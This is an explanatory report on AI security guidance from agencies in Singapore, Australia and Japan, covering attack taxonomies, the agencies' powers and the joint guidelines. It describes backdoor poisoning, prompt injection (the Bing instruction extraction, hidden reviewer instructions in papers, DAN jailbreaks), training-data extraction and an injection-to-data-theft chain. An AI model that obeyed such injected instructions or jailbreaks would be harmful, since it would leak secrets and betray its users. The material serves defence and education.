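# National guidance on securing AI systems in Singapore, Australia and Japan

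## What securing an AI system means and who gives the advice

AI security is the protection of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its data from attackers. The system might be a bank's fraud detector, a hospital's image classifier or an office assistant built on a large language model, a kind of AI that processes and generates text. Its core is a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters that a computer has adjusted by working through examples. Attackers can attack the model, the training data, the application that passes inputs in and answers out, or the servers that run the system. Government agencies in Singapore, Australia and Japan have published advice on AI security since 2023.

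### Attacks on AI, accidents and attacks with AI

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. If a fraudster works out which details to alter so that the model approves a bad application, the bank has a security problem. If the model approves bad loans in a recession because its training data came from good years, that is an AI safety failure, since there was no attack. If the fraudster uses another AI system to clone a customer's voice and phones the bank, that is an attack carried out with AI, and the bank's own model may not be involved.

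The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) cover only attacks on AI systems. They exclude safety, fairness and transparency, as well as the malware, disinformation and deepfake scams that criminals produce with AI. In *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a literature review for the British government, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues count a risk as a security matter only if there is malicious intent and a willing attacker. Nakamura (2025), an official of Japan's communications ministry, likewise treats cyberattacks on AI and cyberattacks that misuse AI as separate threats in *AIとクラウドのセキュリティ確保に向けた取組*.

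The term "AI security" is not used uniformly, though. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) treats AI security as a subset of AI safety, which is why a Japanese body with "safety" in its name publishes a catalogue of attacks. An introduction for the general public by the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) lists corrupted training data and manipulated inputs alongside AI-made scams and the use of AI to find software flaws. These are all reasonable concerns, but their remedies have little in common; checking training data, for example, does nothing to stop a scam that uses a cloned voice. By 2026 the Japanese government was running a separate programme, Project YATA-Shield, against attacks carried out with AI. *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (Shimizu and Ishikawa, 2026) describes it as a response to the possible misuse of frontier models such as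 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### The main kinds of attack

Specialists use the term adversarial machine learning for attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, as opposed to ordinary software flaws.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A crude attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A subtler attack creates a backdoor. For example, the attacker adds a small white square to the corner of some training images and labels them falsely. The trained model then mislabels any image with the square but handles all others normally.

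In an *evasion* attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model perform its task wrongly, without interfering with its training. In the best-known demonstration, researchers added a pattern too faint to see to a picture of a panda, and the model classified it as a gibbon. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate such a change, while one who sees only inputs and outputs has to search for it by trial and error.

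*Extraction* means querying a model in order to copy it. A competitor could send many thousands of pictures to an image-recognition service, record the answers and use them to train a cheap copy. An attacker can also practise evasion on the copy without the owner noticing.

*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a bank trained a model on loan defaults, an attacker who learns that someone's file was in the training data also learns that the person defaulted. The attacker typically trains "shadow" models that imitate the target, knowing which records went into each. The attacker then learns how the shadow models' answers differ between records that were in their training data and records that were not, and looks for the same difference in the target's answers.

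*Prompt injection* affects language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. The attacker places instructions in that text to divert the model from its task. Nakamura gives one example of direct injection and one of indirect injection. In the direct case, Kevin Liu of Stanford University got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to recite its confidential operating instructions in 2023 by telling it to ignore them. The indirect case came to light in 2025, when 18 papers in an online repository were found to contain instructions to AI reviewers such as "give a positive review only". A referee who gave such a paper to an AI assistant would have triggered the attack without typing anything unusual.

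*Supply-chain compromise* is tampering with a component that the owner gets from someone else, such as a dataset, a ready-made model or a software library. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gives the example of a model whose parameters contain encoded malware that attackers can later extract and run on the user's machine.

There are other attacks. Sponge attacks, for instance, use harmless-looking inputs that force a model into so much computation that the service slows or stops. Kiribuchi and colleagues count eleven types in all, and they link each to what the attacker must be able to do and to the property that suffers: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system works as intended) or availability (it stays up). For the six classes above, their findings come to roughly this:

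| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the owner stands to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | A way to get data into the training set | Integrity: the model malfunctions |
| Evasion | The ability to submit inputs, often very many, or knowledge of the model's internals | Integrity: the model malfunctions |
| Extraction | Very many queries | Confidentiality of the model |
| Membership inference | Queries, or knowledge of the model's internals | Confidentiality of the training data |
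| Prompt injection | The ability to submit text, or to plant it where the system will read it | Potentially all three: leaked data, bypassed safeguards, a compromised system |
| Supply-chain compromise (malicious model) | A channel for distributing the model | Potentially all three, through control of the system |

Evasion, extraction, membership inference and prompt injection can all succeed with no more access than an ordinary customer has.

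### Why ordinary security is necessary and not enough

Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that an organisation already protects its network against intruders. Without that protection, defences specific to AI matter little, because a thief who can copy the model file from a badly configured server doesn't need to reconstruct the model through queries. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore takes the same position. An AI system is software, open to intrusion and denial of service like any other, so measures specific to AI supplement the usual ones. These include multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring and least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access it needs.

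These measures fall short because a machine-learning model picks up its task from data. In a conventional program somebody wrote the rules, so a reviewer can find the line that wrongly approves a refund and correct it. A model's owner can print out every parameter, but no single number corresponds to a rule, and researchers who study the insides of models can so far recover only parts of what a model has learned. Testing is of limited help because a model with a backdoor passes every test that does not include the trigger. Access controls also do little when the attack is an odd picture or a planted sentence from a properly logged-in user. The damage may also appear long after the attack. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes poisoned training data that corrupts a model's behaviour months later. There is no faulty line to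 patch, so the owner may have to clean the data and train the model again.

Researchers have built defences for the model itself, but Martinez del Rincon and colleagues analysed 323 academic papers from 2013 to 2023 and found that these defences had not been tested well. The strongest and most widespread defence was adversarial training, in which developers show the model examples of attacks while it learns. It has no mathematical guarantee, and the reviewers found no evaluation of it outside laboratory conditions. "Certifiable" defences are proven to work against attacks up to a given strength, but they reduce accuracy on normal inputs and increase training time by several orders of magnitude. The attacks in these papers were also often unrealistic. In 60% of the papers, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, which real attackers seldom have, so laboratory success rates probably overstate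 the danger to a typical system.

The review stops at the end of 2023, and some of this will have changed. It still helps explain why much of the official advice concerns the model's surroundings: who can access it, where its data come from, what it is allowed to do and what the logs record. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warns that hardening the model alone is not enough, and suggests that organisations assess risks more often than for conventional software.

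### The agencies and their powers

In Singapore, one body covers the whole subject, the Cyber Security Agency, which the government formed in 2015. It belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information manages it, according to the agency's *Who We Are*. The agency is also a regulator. Under the Cybersecurity Act 2018, whose text LawPlayer reproduces, a Commissioner of Cybersecurity oversees the security of computer systems in the country, and since 31 October 2025 the Commissioner's office has carried the agency's name in law. The agency's binding powers apply mainly to critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which essential services depend. Its AI guidelines are voluntary and address a much wider group, "system owners", meaning organisations that adopt and run an AI system, whether or not they built the model.

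In Australia, the advice comes from an intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. *ASD's purpose* describes it as a statutory agency in the Defence portfolio that collects foreign signals intelligence and gives cyber security advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, whose name appears on much of the guidance, is part of the Directorate and publishes its technical advice. *ASD's role in cyber security* (2024), a note for lawyers, states that the Directorate is "not a government regulatory body". By law, when an organisation voluntarily tells the Directorate about an incident, the Directorate may not pass the information to a regulator for use in a civil or regulatory case against that organisation. This protection does not cover reports that the law already requires, and a regulator can still use its own powers to question the organisation directly. Within those limits,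 a company that suspects someone has tampered with its model can ask for help without giving a regulator evidence against itself, which would be harder to arrange if the Directorate were also a regulator.

In Japan the work is spread over at least four bodies:

- The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) is responsible for telecommunications and for local government. It convened an expert group on AI security in September 2025, and the technical guideline of March 2026 came out of that work.
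- The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is responsible for electricity, gas, chemicals, credit payments and oil. With MIC it issues the AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary code in which security is one principle among several.
- The Japan AI Safety Institute only advises. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated bodies founded it in February 2024 to support the government's work on AI safety, and its secretariat sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency.
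- The National Cybersecurity Office, in the Cabinet Secretariat, coordinates the ministries. It opened on 1 July 2025, as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Opening Ceremony of the National Cybersecurity Office* (2025) records, and took over from an earlier cabinet centre.

MIC and METI regulate their own sectors, but neither has used that role to make AI security compulsory across the economy. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the country's approach to AI safety as mainly "soft law", meaning guidelines.

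### Two shared catalogues of attacks

These agencies draw on a US government taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2) and two public catalogues for their lists of threats.

MITRE ATLAS, produced by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, extends ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional hacking methods that security teams have long used. Each column of the ATLAS matrix lists the techniques for one tactic, meaning something the attacker wants to achieve. The "exfiltration" column, for example, includes extracting data through the interface that the model's customers use. Some techniques are specific to AI and others come directly from ATT&CK, which reflects how real intrusions mix the two. Case studies show how attackers combine techniques. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with little human involvement), to find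 the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on and defenders can block.

ATLAS changes quickly. The copy the Singapore agency printed in October 2024 has 14 tactics. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, an entry in a training site's glossary, lists 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that one project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, in work that included expanding coverage of AI agents. An organisation that works from the printed table therefore misses much of what attackers have tried since.

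OWASP, an international organisation for software security, is best known for a ranked list of the ten worst weaknesses in web applications. It has made similar lists for machine learning and for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition of the language-model list includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and weaknesses in the supply chain. OWASP also maintains the AI Exchange, an open document that matches threats with controls, which are specific measures that reduce a risk. The document contributes to standards for the European Union's AI Act.

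Kiribuchi and colleagues find the OWASP list clear and practical, but they also find that it gives little detail on what an attacker must be able to do and is narrow because it concentrates on language models. ATLAS also has gaps. The version they compared in 2025 had no entry for adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a model further to remove its safeguards. The Singapore agency refers readers to both catalogues, and the Australian Signals Directorate refers them to ATLAS, so a security team that works in both countries can at least use one set of names.

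### Guidance, standards, certification and legal duties

The weight of a piece of advice depends on the kind of document it appears in. For example, logging the inputs to an AI system lets investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore writes in its guidelines that system owners "may wish to" do this. Because this is guidance, an owner who declines breaks no rule. The accompanying handbook of controls has no more force, and the agency describes it as "not prescriptive" on its page for the *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024).

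A technical standard turns advice into requirements precise enough for someone to check. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends referring to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, though it covers far more than security. Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. For certification, an outside assessor confirms that the organisation meets the requirements, for example by asking to see the logs where logging is required. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the assessors.

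A legal duty applies whether or not the organisation agrees to it. For example, a 2025 Japanese law on general cyber security requires operators of key infrastructure to notify the government of certain computers they install and to report incidents, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the bill, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律案*.

In July 2026 the Japanese government adopted "unified standards" for cyber security in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which are expected to take effect in October. Despite their name, Shimizu and Ishikawa explain, the standards are written mainly for government bodies. A power company cannot be certified against them, and their requirements reach it through the safety standards that ministries and industry associations set for each sector.

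## 2023 to 2024: joint guidelines and Australia's advice to organisations that use AI

*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published on 27 November 2023, was the first AI security guidance that agencies from Singapore, Australia and Japan all signed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work and developed the guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Two more joint documents followed within five months. All three are co-sealed publications, meaning one country's agency leads the work and agencies in other countries also issue the result under their names.

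| Document | Lead agency | Signatories among the three countries | Main readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, November 2023 | NCSC (Britain), with CISA (United States) | Singapore, Australia, Japan | Providers of AI systems |
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, January 2024 | Australian Signals Directorate | Singapore, Australia, Japan | Organisations that use AI |
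| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 | National Security Agency (United States) | Australia | Organisations that host a model someone else developed |

### The guidelines of November 2023

The Australian Cyber Security Centre signed for Australia and the Cyber Security Agency for Singapore. Japan's signatories were the National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC), which preceded the National Cybersecurity Office, and the Cabinet Office's Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy. The ministries MIC and METI did not sign. In all, 23 bodies from 18 countries signed, including the British and American agencies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that contributed.

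The guidelines address "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on a rented model and gives it the bank's name is therefore a provider, even though it did not train the model. The agencies want providers to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users seldom know enough about a system to judge its risks. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users about the risk they are accepting and how to use the product safely.

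The advice follows a lifecycle approach, with controls for each of four stages:

- *Secure design.* The provider first checks that AI suits the task at all, then works out who might attack the system and what an attack would do. It treats a model file from outside as untrusted code, since loading one can run hidden instructions on the provider's machine. If the model can trigger actions, such as changing files, the provider limits which ones.
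- *Secure development.* Suppliers of models and data meet the same standards as suppliers of other software, and the provider has an alternative ready for any system it cannot do without. It records where training data came from, keeps track of models, prompts and logs as assets worth stealing, and can restore a known good version.
- *Secure deployment.* The provider controls access to the model and publishes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It releases a system only after security testing, and gives customers good audit logs at no extra charge.
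- *Secure operation and maintenance.* The provider watches inputs and outputs for signs of attack. It treats a major update like a new version, because a change to the data, the model or even a prompt can change how the system behaves. Outside researchers have its permission to look for flaws and report them.

Much of this is ordinary good practice for software, and the agencies say they aligned it with existing software frameworks. The guidelines are also general. They describe a provider that already does everything right ("You treat logs as sensitive data") but don't specify how long to keep the logs or how much testing is enough. Satter and Bartz's Reuters report, *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, called the agreement non-binding and its recommendations mostly general.

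Signing committed the agencies to very little. The British announcement, NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, says the other countries' agencies agreed to "endorse and co-seal" the text. The guidelines set no deadline for signatories and do not require them to turn the advice into national rules. Under a disclaimer, the information is provided "as is" and liability is excluded as far as the law allows. The only continuing promise came from the two lead agencies, the NCSC and CISA, which Claire W wrote in an NCSC blog post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, would review the guidelines regularly.

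Each signatory promoted the guidelines at home in its own way. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) posted them on its website the same day for Australian businesses and government, and later added a version in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's short notice, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), introduced them as British-led and endorsed by the agency. Japan's NISC announced its signature a day later and provided a provisional Japanese translation. According to SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre, the text was meant to complement the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on principles for advanced AI.

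Although the guidelines are voluntary, they might still acquire some legal weight in the United States. Many American laws require "reasonable" security without defining it, and *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, a law firm's commentary on JD Supra, suggested that regulators might use the guidelines to decide what is reasonable for AI.

### *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*: the threats

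On 24 January 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* for organisations that use AI systems built by others, and referred developers to the November guidelines. Even if providers follow those guidelines in full, their customers still have decisions to make. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot, for example, decides what its staff type in and whether anyone checks the answers, although it has no say in how the vendor trained the model. Fourteen agencies from ten other countries joined the directorate in publishing the guidance, including the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the same two Japanese bodies as before.

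The publication begins with *data poisoning*. An attacker can add records to the training data, change existing ones, or corrupt a source that the developer later uses. Attackers can also poison a model through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, or through user feedback. The publication's example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft tried out in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so users could poison its training data without breaking into any system. They tweeted abuse at it to do this, and it began to abuse other users.

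The Directorate lists two attacks under *input manipulation*. The first is prompt injection, illustrated by "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of prompts that told ChatGPT to take on an identity free of its usual safety restrictions. OpenAI tried to block them, but users repeatedly got round the blocks with new versions. In this example, the attacker was the user and the target was the vendor's safeguards. The publication mentions "hidden commands" but gives no example of indirect injection, which is the greater worry for a company whose assistant reads incoming email.

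The second attack is the adversarial example, also called an evasion attack. The Directorate imagines a music-sharing service that uses AI to check uploads for copyright. A user speeds up a protected song slightly, so it passes the check but listeners still recognise it.

*False output from generative models*, usually called hallucination, can occur without an attacker. In 2023 a federal judge in New York reportedly found that a legal brief cited at least six cases that did not exist. The lawyer had used ChatGPT for research and said in an affidavit that he had not known its content could be false. This is a safety failure rather than a security failure, but it probably still belongs in a guide for users, because a manager deciding how far to rely on a chatbot has to deal with both kinds.

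The *privacy and intellectual property* heading has no case under it. The worry is that staff will enter customers' personal details or the company's designs into a generative AI system, and that the vendor will then train on them, influencing the answers other people get. Again, the cause may be a hurried employee rather than an attacker.

The Directorate illustrates *model theft*, or extraction, with a hypothetical competitor that copies an insurance company's model for producing quotes to avoid the cost of developing one. It covers the theft of training data under the same heading and gives a real example. In November 2023, researchers reported that when they told ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it began to output pieces of its training data at a much higher rate than in normal use, and that some of these pieces identified real people.

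CISA (2024) listed a sixth threat, "re-identification of anonymized data", when it announced that it had joined the Australian-led work, but the publication itself has no heading or case for it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) had explained the threat two months earlier in an introduction for the general public, which it published alone. Organisations strip names from personal data before they share it, and it should then take a great deal of effort to work out whose record is whose. AI may make that much easier because it can process large collections of data together. The attacker uses AI to do this, and the organisation that released the data may not use any AI itself.

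Together, the cases are weaker evidence of danger to an ordinary user organisation than they may seem. The Tay, DAN and repeated-word incidents were real, but they involved chatbots that large technology companies had opened to the public. The music service and insurer cases are hypothetical. The lawyer's case is the only real one in which a customer's own work went wrong, and nobody attacked him. This does not make the threats unreal, but a company reading the publication in 2024 would have learned more about how the attacks work than about how likely it was to suffer one.

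### The twelve questions

The second half of the publication consists of twelve questions for an organisation to ask itself, with advice on each. The Directorate explains that few regulations existed to make AI systems secure, so organisations had to weigh the risks themselves.

The first question is whether the organisation has applied its own country's general cyber security framework. Several other questions apply familiar security controls to AI. Users should need phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key, both to log in and to access stored training data. Few accounts should have special privileges, and the organisation should review these accounts regularly and disable idle ones. These measures make poisoning and theft harder for an outsider with a stolen password, but they would not have stopped the people who poisoned Tay by tweeting at it.

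After a poisoning attack, the owner of a machine learning model can restore a clean backup of the training data and train the model again. This works only if the backup was made before the attack, and the Directorate warns that keeping such copies can take a lot of resources.

An organisation should consider a trial with a defined scope and criteria for success before it adopts a system. A trial shows whether the system works with the organisation's firewalls and logging tools, and where it fails while little is at stake. The organisation should also prefer vendors that are open about how they developed and tested their systems, and consider whether the system follows the November guidelines. Buyers can therefore ask vendors for the practices that the guidelines recommend to providers. But the guidelines came with no assessment or certificate, so a small buyer would have had to rely largely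 on the vendor's word.

Two more questions concern the system's limits and the people who use it. If a model sorts data, its owner should know how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses something. Staff need to know which information they may enter, how far they can trust the output and how to check it.

The advice on "health checks" is less satisfactory. A model can get worse over time because the world no longer resembles its training data, a problem called data drift. The Directorate suggests that updating the training data with data from normal use can help. But Tay learned from that kind of data, and an organisation that doesn't screen it gives attackers a route into the model. The November guidelines are more careful, because they call for checks on user feedback and other continuous-learning data before the data goes into a model.

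The Directorate recommends recording what normal activity looks like so that unusual events stand out during monitoring. Very frequent, repetitive prompts, for example, can be a sign of automated prompt injection. The last question is what the organisation will do when something goes wrong, and the answer should be in its incident response plan, with named roles.

The publication covers both systems that an organisation hosts and systems that a vendor hosts, but it labels only some of the advice accordingly. Sorted by what each kind of user can actually control, the main points are roughly these:

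| Matter | The organisation hosts the system | A vendor hosts the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Protect private data, if necessary with privacy-enhancing technologies | Find out where data goes, whether inputs retrain the model and what happens to data when the contract ends; consider a private version |
| Access | Restrict the model, the training data and the development and production environments | Restrict staff accounts |
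| Backups | Keep copies of the model and any training data | Ask the vendor, who holds the model |
| Logs | Record inputs, outputs, network activity and logins | Record inputs and outputs as far as the service allows |
| Incidents | Plan for recovery and for keeping the business running | Check the vendor's availability commitments and make the contract say who handles what |

A customer of a hosted chatbot therefore does much of its security work through the contract. This favours large customers, because a small business usually has to accept a vendor's standard terms or find another vendor.

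Dudley-Nicholson's Australian Associated Press article, *New rules warn of AI data poisoning, attacks and theft*, reported two academics' reactions to the guidance. Simon Lucey, director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, welcomed it and said that the cause of an AI mistake is often very hard to trace. Erica Mealy, a computer science lecturer at the University of the Sunshine Coast, called the guidance a "great first step".

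### *Deploying AI Systems Securely*: advice for those who host a model

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for organisations that run AI systems developed by others on their own premises or in a private cloud. These organisations can do much more to secure a system than those that rent access, and they have more to protect. The guidance expands the last two stages of the November guidelines, deployment and operation, and draws on the mitigations in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. It does not apply to organisations that only use AI deployed by others.

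The document was the first release from the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the partners as CISA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. These four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and no Singaporean or Japanese agency signed. The NSA (2024) intended the document for owners of US national security systems and for defence companies, which explains why some of it is demanding.

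Its most distinctive advice concerns the model's weights, which make up most of its parameters. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and gets the benefit of the computing time, data and expertise that went into it. The agencies recommend keeping the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module, a device built to guard cryptographic keys. Access should require two authorised people acting together, so that one stolen account or disloyal employee is not enough. The interface through which users query the model should return only the data the task needs, because extra detail helps an attacker reconstruct the training data.

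The agencies also tell organisations not to run a new model in their working environment straight away. Staff should first inspect it in a secure, separate zone, scan it for malicious code with approved tools where these exist, and confirm its origin and integrity with digital signatures and hashes. They should keep an encrypted copy of each release, with the keys stored elsewhere, so they can return to the last good version if an update causes problems or an attacker gets in. Organisations should retest the model after any change, including with deliberate attempts to fool it, and fully evaluate a new version before putting it into service.

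*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* asks whether an organisation monitors its system. The NSA's document gives more detail on what to collect (inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors) and recommends automatic alerts and a way to cut off suspicious users or disconnect the model entirely in a major incident. It also recommends having outside experts test the system before launch. It assigns AI security to whoever is already accountable for the organisation's cyber security, and says the organisation should require a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how) from the main developer. An organisation that runs a free model from the internet may have no developer to ask for one.

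Few organisations need all of this. If a company uses a model that anyone can download, keeping the original weights secret achieves little, and two-person access would mostly slow down its own staff. Checks against tampering are still worthwhile, because an altered copy could contain a backdoor or malware. Strict secrecy matters much more once the company has fine-tuned the model on confidential data. The agencies tell organisations to adapt the advice to their own uses and threats.

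### Why Australia co-seals

Co-sealing is also common in cyber security outside AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes publish series to sound alarm on cyber security threats*, for instance, announced four publications on devices that connect internal networks to the internet, including the first guidance that the Canadian centre had written with the joint endorsement of its Five Eyes partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* reports that the Directorate led or contributed to a wide range of joint products, and presents cooperation with other countries as a way to use more capability and expertise for regional security.

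The field is young, so it helped that Australia could draw on the expertise of the NCSC, which had published principles for securing machine learning in 2022, and, through the joint guidelines, on that of companies that build the largest models. Shared advice also suits companies that sell the same AI service in Sydney, Singapore and Tokyo, which would rather read one document than three. A request for free audit logs is harder to ignore when agencies from 18 countries make it. Most of the Directorate's later AI publications have also been joint. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office has continued to take part, endorsing joint guidance on AI supply chains, according to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). In May 2026 the Five Eyes agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*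 (2026).

Joint guidance makes it harder to say what Australian policy is, because advice for eleven countries cannot rest on one country's law or security framework. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* tells organisations to meet their privacy obligations, but it refers them to Canada's privacy commissioner for privacy principles on generative AI, even though Australia led the work. The NSA's document ties many of its recommendations to CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, an American baseline. An Australian company has to work out which Australian requirements correspond to those goals.

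The joint text tells readers to apply the framework "relevant to your jurisdiction" and mentions Australia's own only in the further reading. The Australian Signals Directorate's domestic announcement, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence*, makes Australia's framework the first step. It also tells businesses to apply the advice alongside the Essential Eight, the measures that the Directorate considers most effective against cyber threats in general. The Essential Eight were designed for office networks connected to the internet, so they protect the systems around an AI model better than the model itself. The announcement is also dated because the Directorate released the ASD Essentials, which build on the Essential Eight, in October 2026.

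A signature is also weak evidence of what an agency contributed or how strongly it supports each recommendation. The Australian government was also making AI policy through other channels. Dudley-Nicholson noted that it had published an interim report on mandatory and voluntary rules for safe and responsible AI a week before *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* appeared. The Directorate's advice was official, but it did not set out what the government would require.

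Revisions make it even less clear who owns the guidance. By November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate had added a short summary above the 2024 text on its website, with advice such as not entering sensitive information into AI tools without approval. The page still named the foreign partners, including NISC, which no longer existed under that name, and did not make clear whether they had endorsed the summary.

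## October 2024: Singapore's Guidelines and Companion Guide

On 15 October 2024 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which had signed two of the three joint documents, published its own advice in two parts, the *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* and the *Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*. According to the agency's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it drew on the joint guidelines of November 2023, a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for machine learning.

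A system owner may develop its own AI product, host someone else's model or subscribe to a chatbot, so the advice has to suit very different organisations. Loh Chee Keong (2025), the agency's lead consultant for AI security, compared the earlier texts in *Securing AI Systems*, a talk to security professionals. Loh described the NSA's document as fairly specific about deployment but less specific about development.

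### Two documents and a consultation

The Guidelines run to 19 pages, but the fourteen guidelines themselves take up only four. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024) calls them "evergreen principles". "Secure the supply chain", for example, should still be good advice in ten years. The specific controls will become outdated much faster, so the agency put them in the Companion Guide, which it wrote with AI and security practitioners and expects to revise. Neither document is mandatory, although the agency "strongly" encourages system owners to consider the principles.

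The agency mostly, but not completely, separated lasting material from material that will date quickly. It printed the fast-changing ATLAS matrix in an annex to the Guidelines, and it promises on its website to update both documents.

From 31 July to 15 September 2024, the agency invited international partners, industry, academics and the public to comment on drafts. It received 28 submissions, from AI and technology companies, cyber security firms and professional associations. It does not mention any from hospitals, banks or shops, so companies that sell AI and security may have had more influence on the text than the organisations that buy them.

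The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported that the feedback helped it give clearer advice and bring the text closer to international standards, but it gave no examples. The overall structure seems to have stayed the same. A summary of the draft in the National Law Review already includes the five lifecycle stages and the evaluation of residual risk, and the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists the subjects of all fourteen guidelines.

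It is unclear whether the agency has revised the Companion Guide since. *Singapore's Cyber Security Agency Releases Comprehensive Guides to Enhance AI System Security* (Werner, 2024), a trade article updated in September 2025, reported that the agency had added clarifications in May 2025 on testing models against attack and retraining them securely. The agency's own pages do not confirm this. *Securing Agentic AI* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, June 2026) introduces a separate addendum on AI agents, but still dates the Guidelines and Companion Guide to October 2024 and mentions no revision.

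### The four-step risk assessment

The agency asks system owners to begin with a risk assessment, because AI systems vary too much for one set of measures to suit them all. Suppose a chain of clinics wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions and books appointments. The four steps might go like this:

1. *Assess the risks.* The clinics work out who might attack the chatbot and how. A patient might use prompt injection to see other people's appointments, for example, or someone might flood the service with requests until it stops. The agency refers owners to its existing guides on threat modelling and on risk assessment for critical information infrastructure, but they can use their own method.
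2. *Prioritise.* The clinics rank the risks by level and impact, and by the resources they have. Exposed medical appointments would probably come first. Theft of the model would come near the bottom if the clinics rent a model that anyone else can rent too.
3. *Implement controls.* The clinics choose measures for each stage of the system's life, for instance from the Companion Guide. They might let the chatbot open only the records of the patient who is logged in.
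4. *Evaluate the residual risk.* This is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The clinics either accept it or do more to reduce it.

Loh points out that an organisation can cover the first, second and fourth steps with its existing risk framework, so only the choice of controls needs material written for AI. This makes the process easier to adopt. However, the first step is harder than it looks, because people can't rank an attack they don't know exists, and an ordinary list of corporate risks has no entry for poisoned training data.

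The fourth step follows from Loh's view that, for now, organisations can manage but not eliminate the security risks of AI. Loh gives three reasons why AI is harder to secure than other software. Developers take many components from open-source platforms, which increases supply-chain risks. Data change over time, which can degrade a model. And a model's behaviour can be partly random, so a tester may not be able to reproduce a bad answer. Changing data and random behaviour help explain why the agency wants owners to repeat the assessment more often than for conventional systems.

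The agency does not limit how much risk an owner may accept or specify who in the organisation should accept it. The clinics could therefore complete all four steps, decide that leaked appointments were tolerable and launch the chatbot.

### The ATLAS matrix in Annex A

Annex A is meant to help with the first step. It reproduces the ATLAS matrix as a table, with each row listing the techniques for one of the attacker's aims. Orange boxes mark the techniques specific to AI, and white boxes mark those from ATT&CK. A security team will recognise the ATT&CK techniques, such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts, and can concentrate on learning the ones specific to AI.

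The clinics could use the table to trace an attack from start to finish, since each step has its own entry. An outsider gets access to the model by using the product, as any patient does, then injects a prompt, extracts the chatbot's confidential instructions and uses what they reveal to reach patient data. Prompt injection appears in four rows because an attacker can use it to get in, stay in, gain extra privileges and avoid detection, so a team that treats it only as a way to get rude replies from a chatbot will underestimate it.

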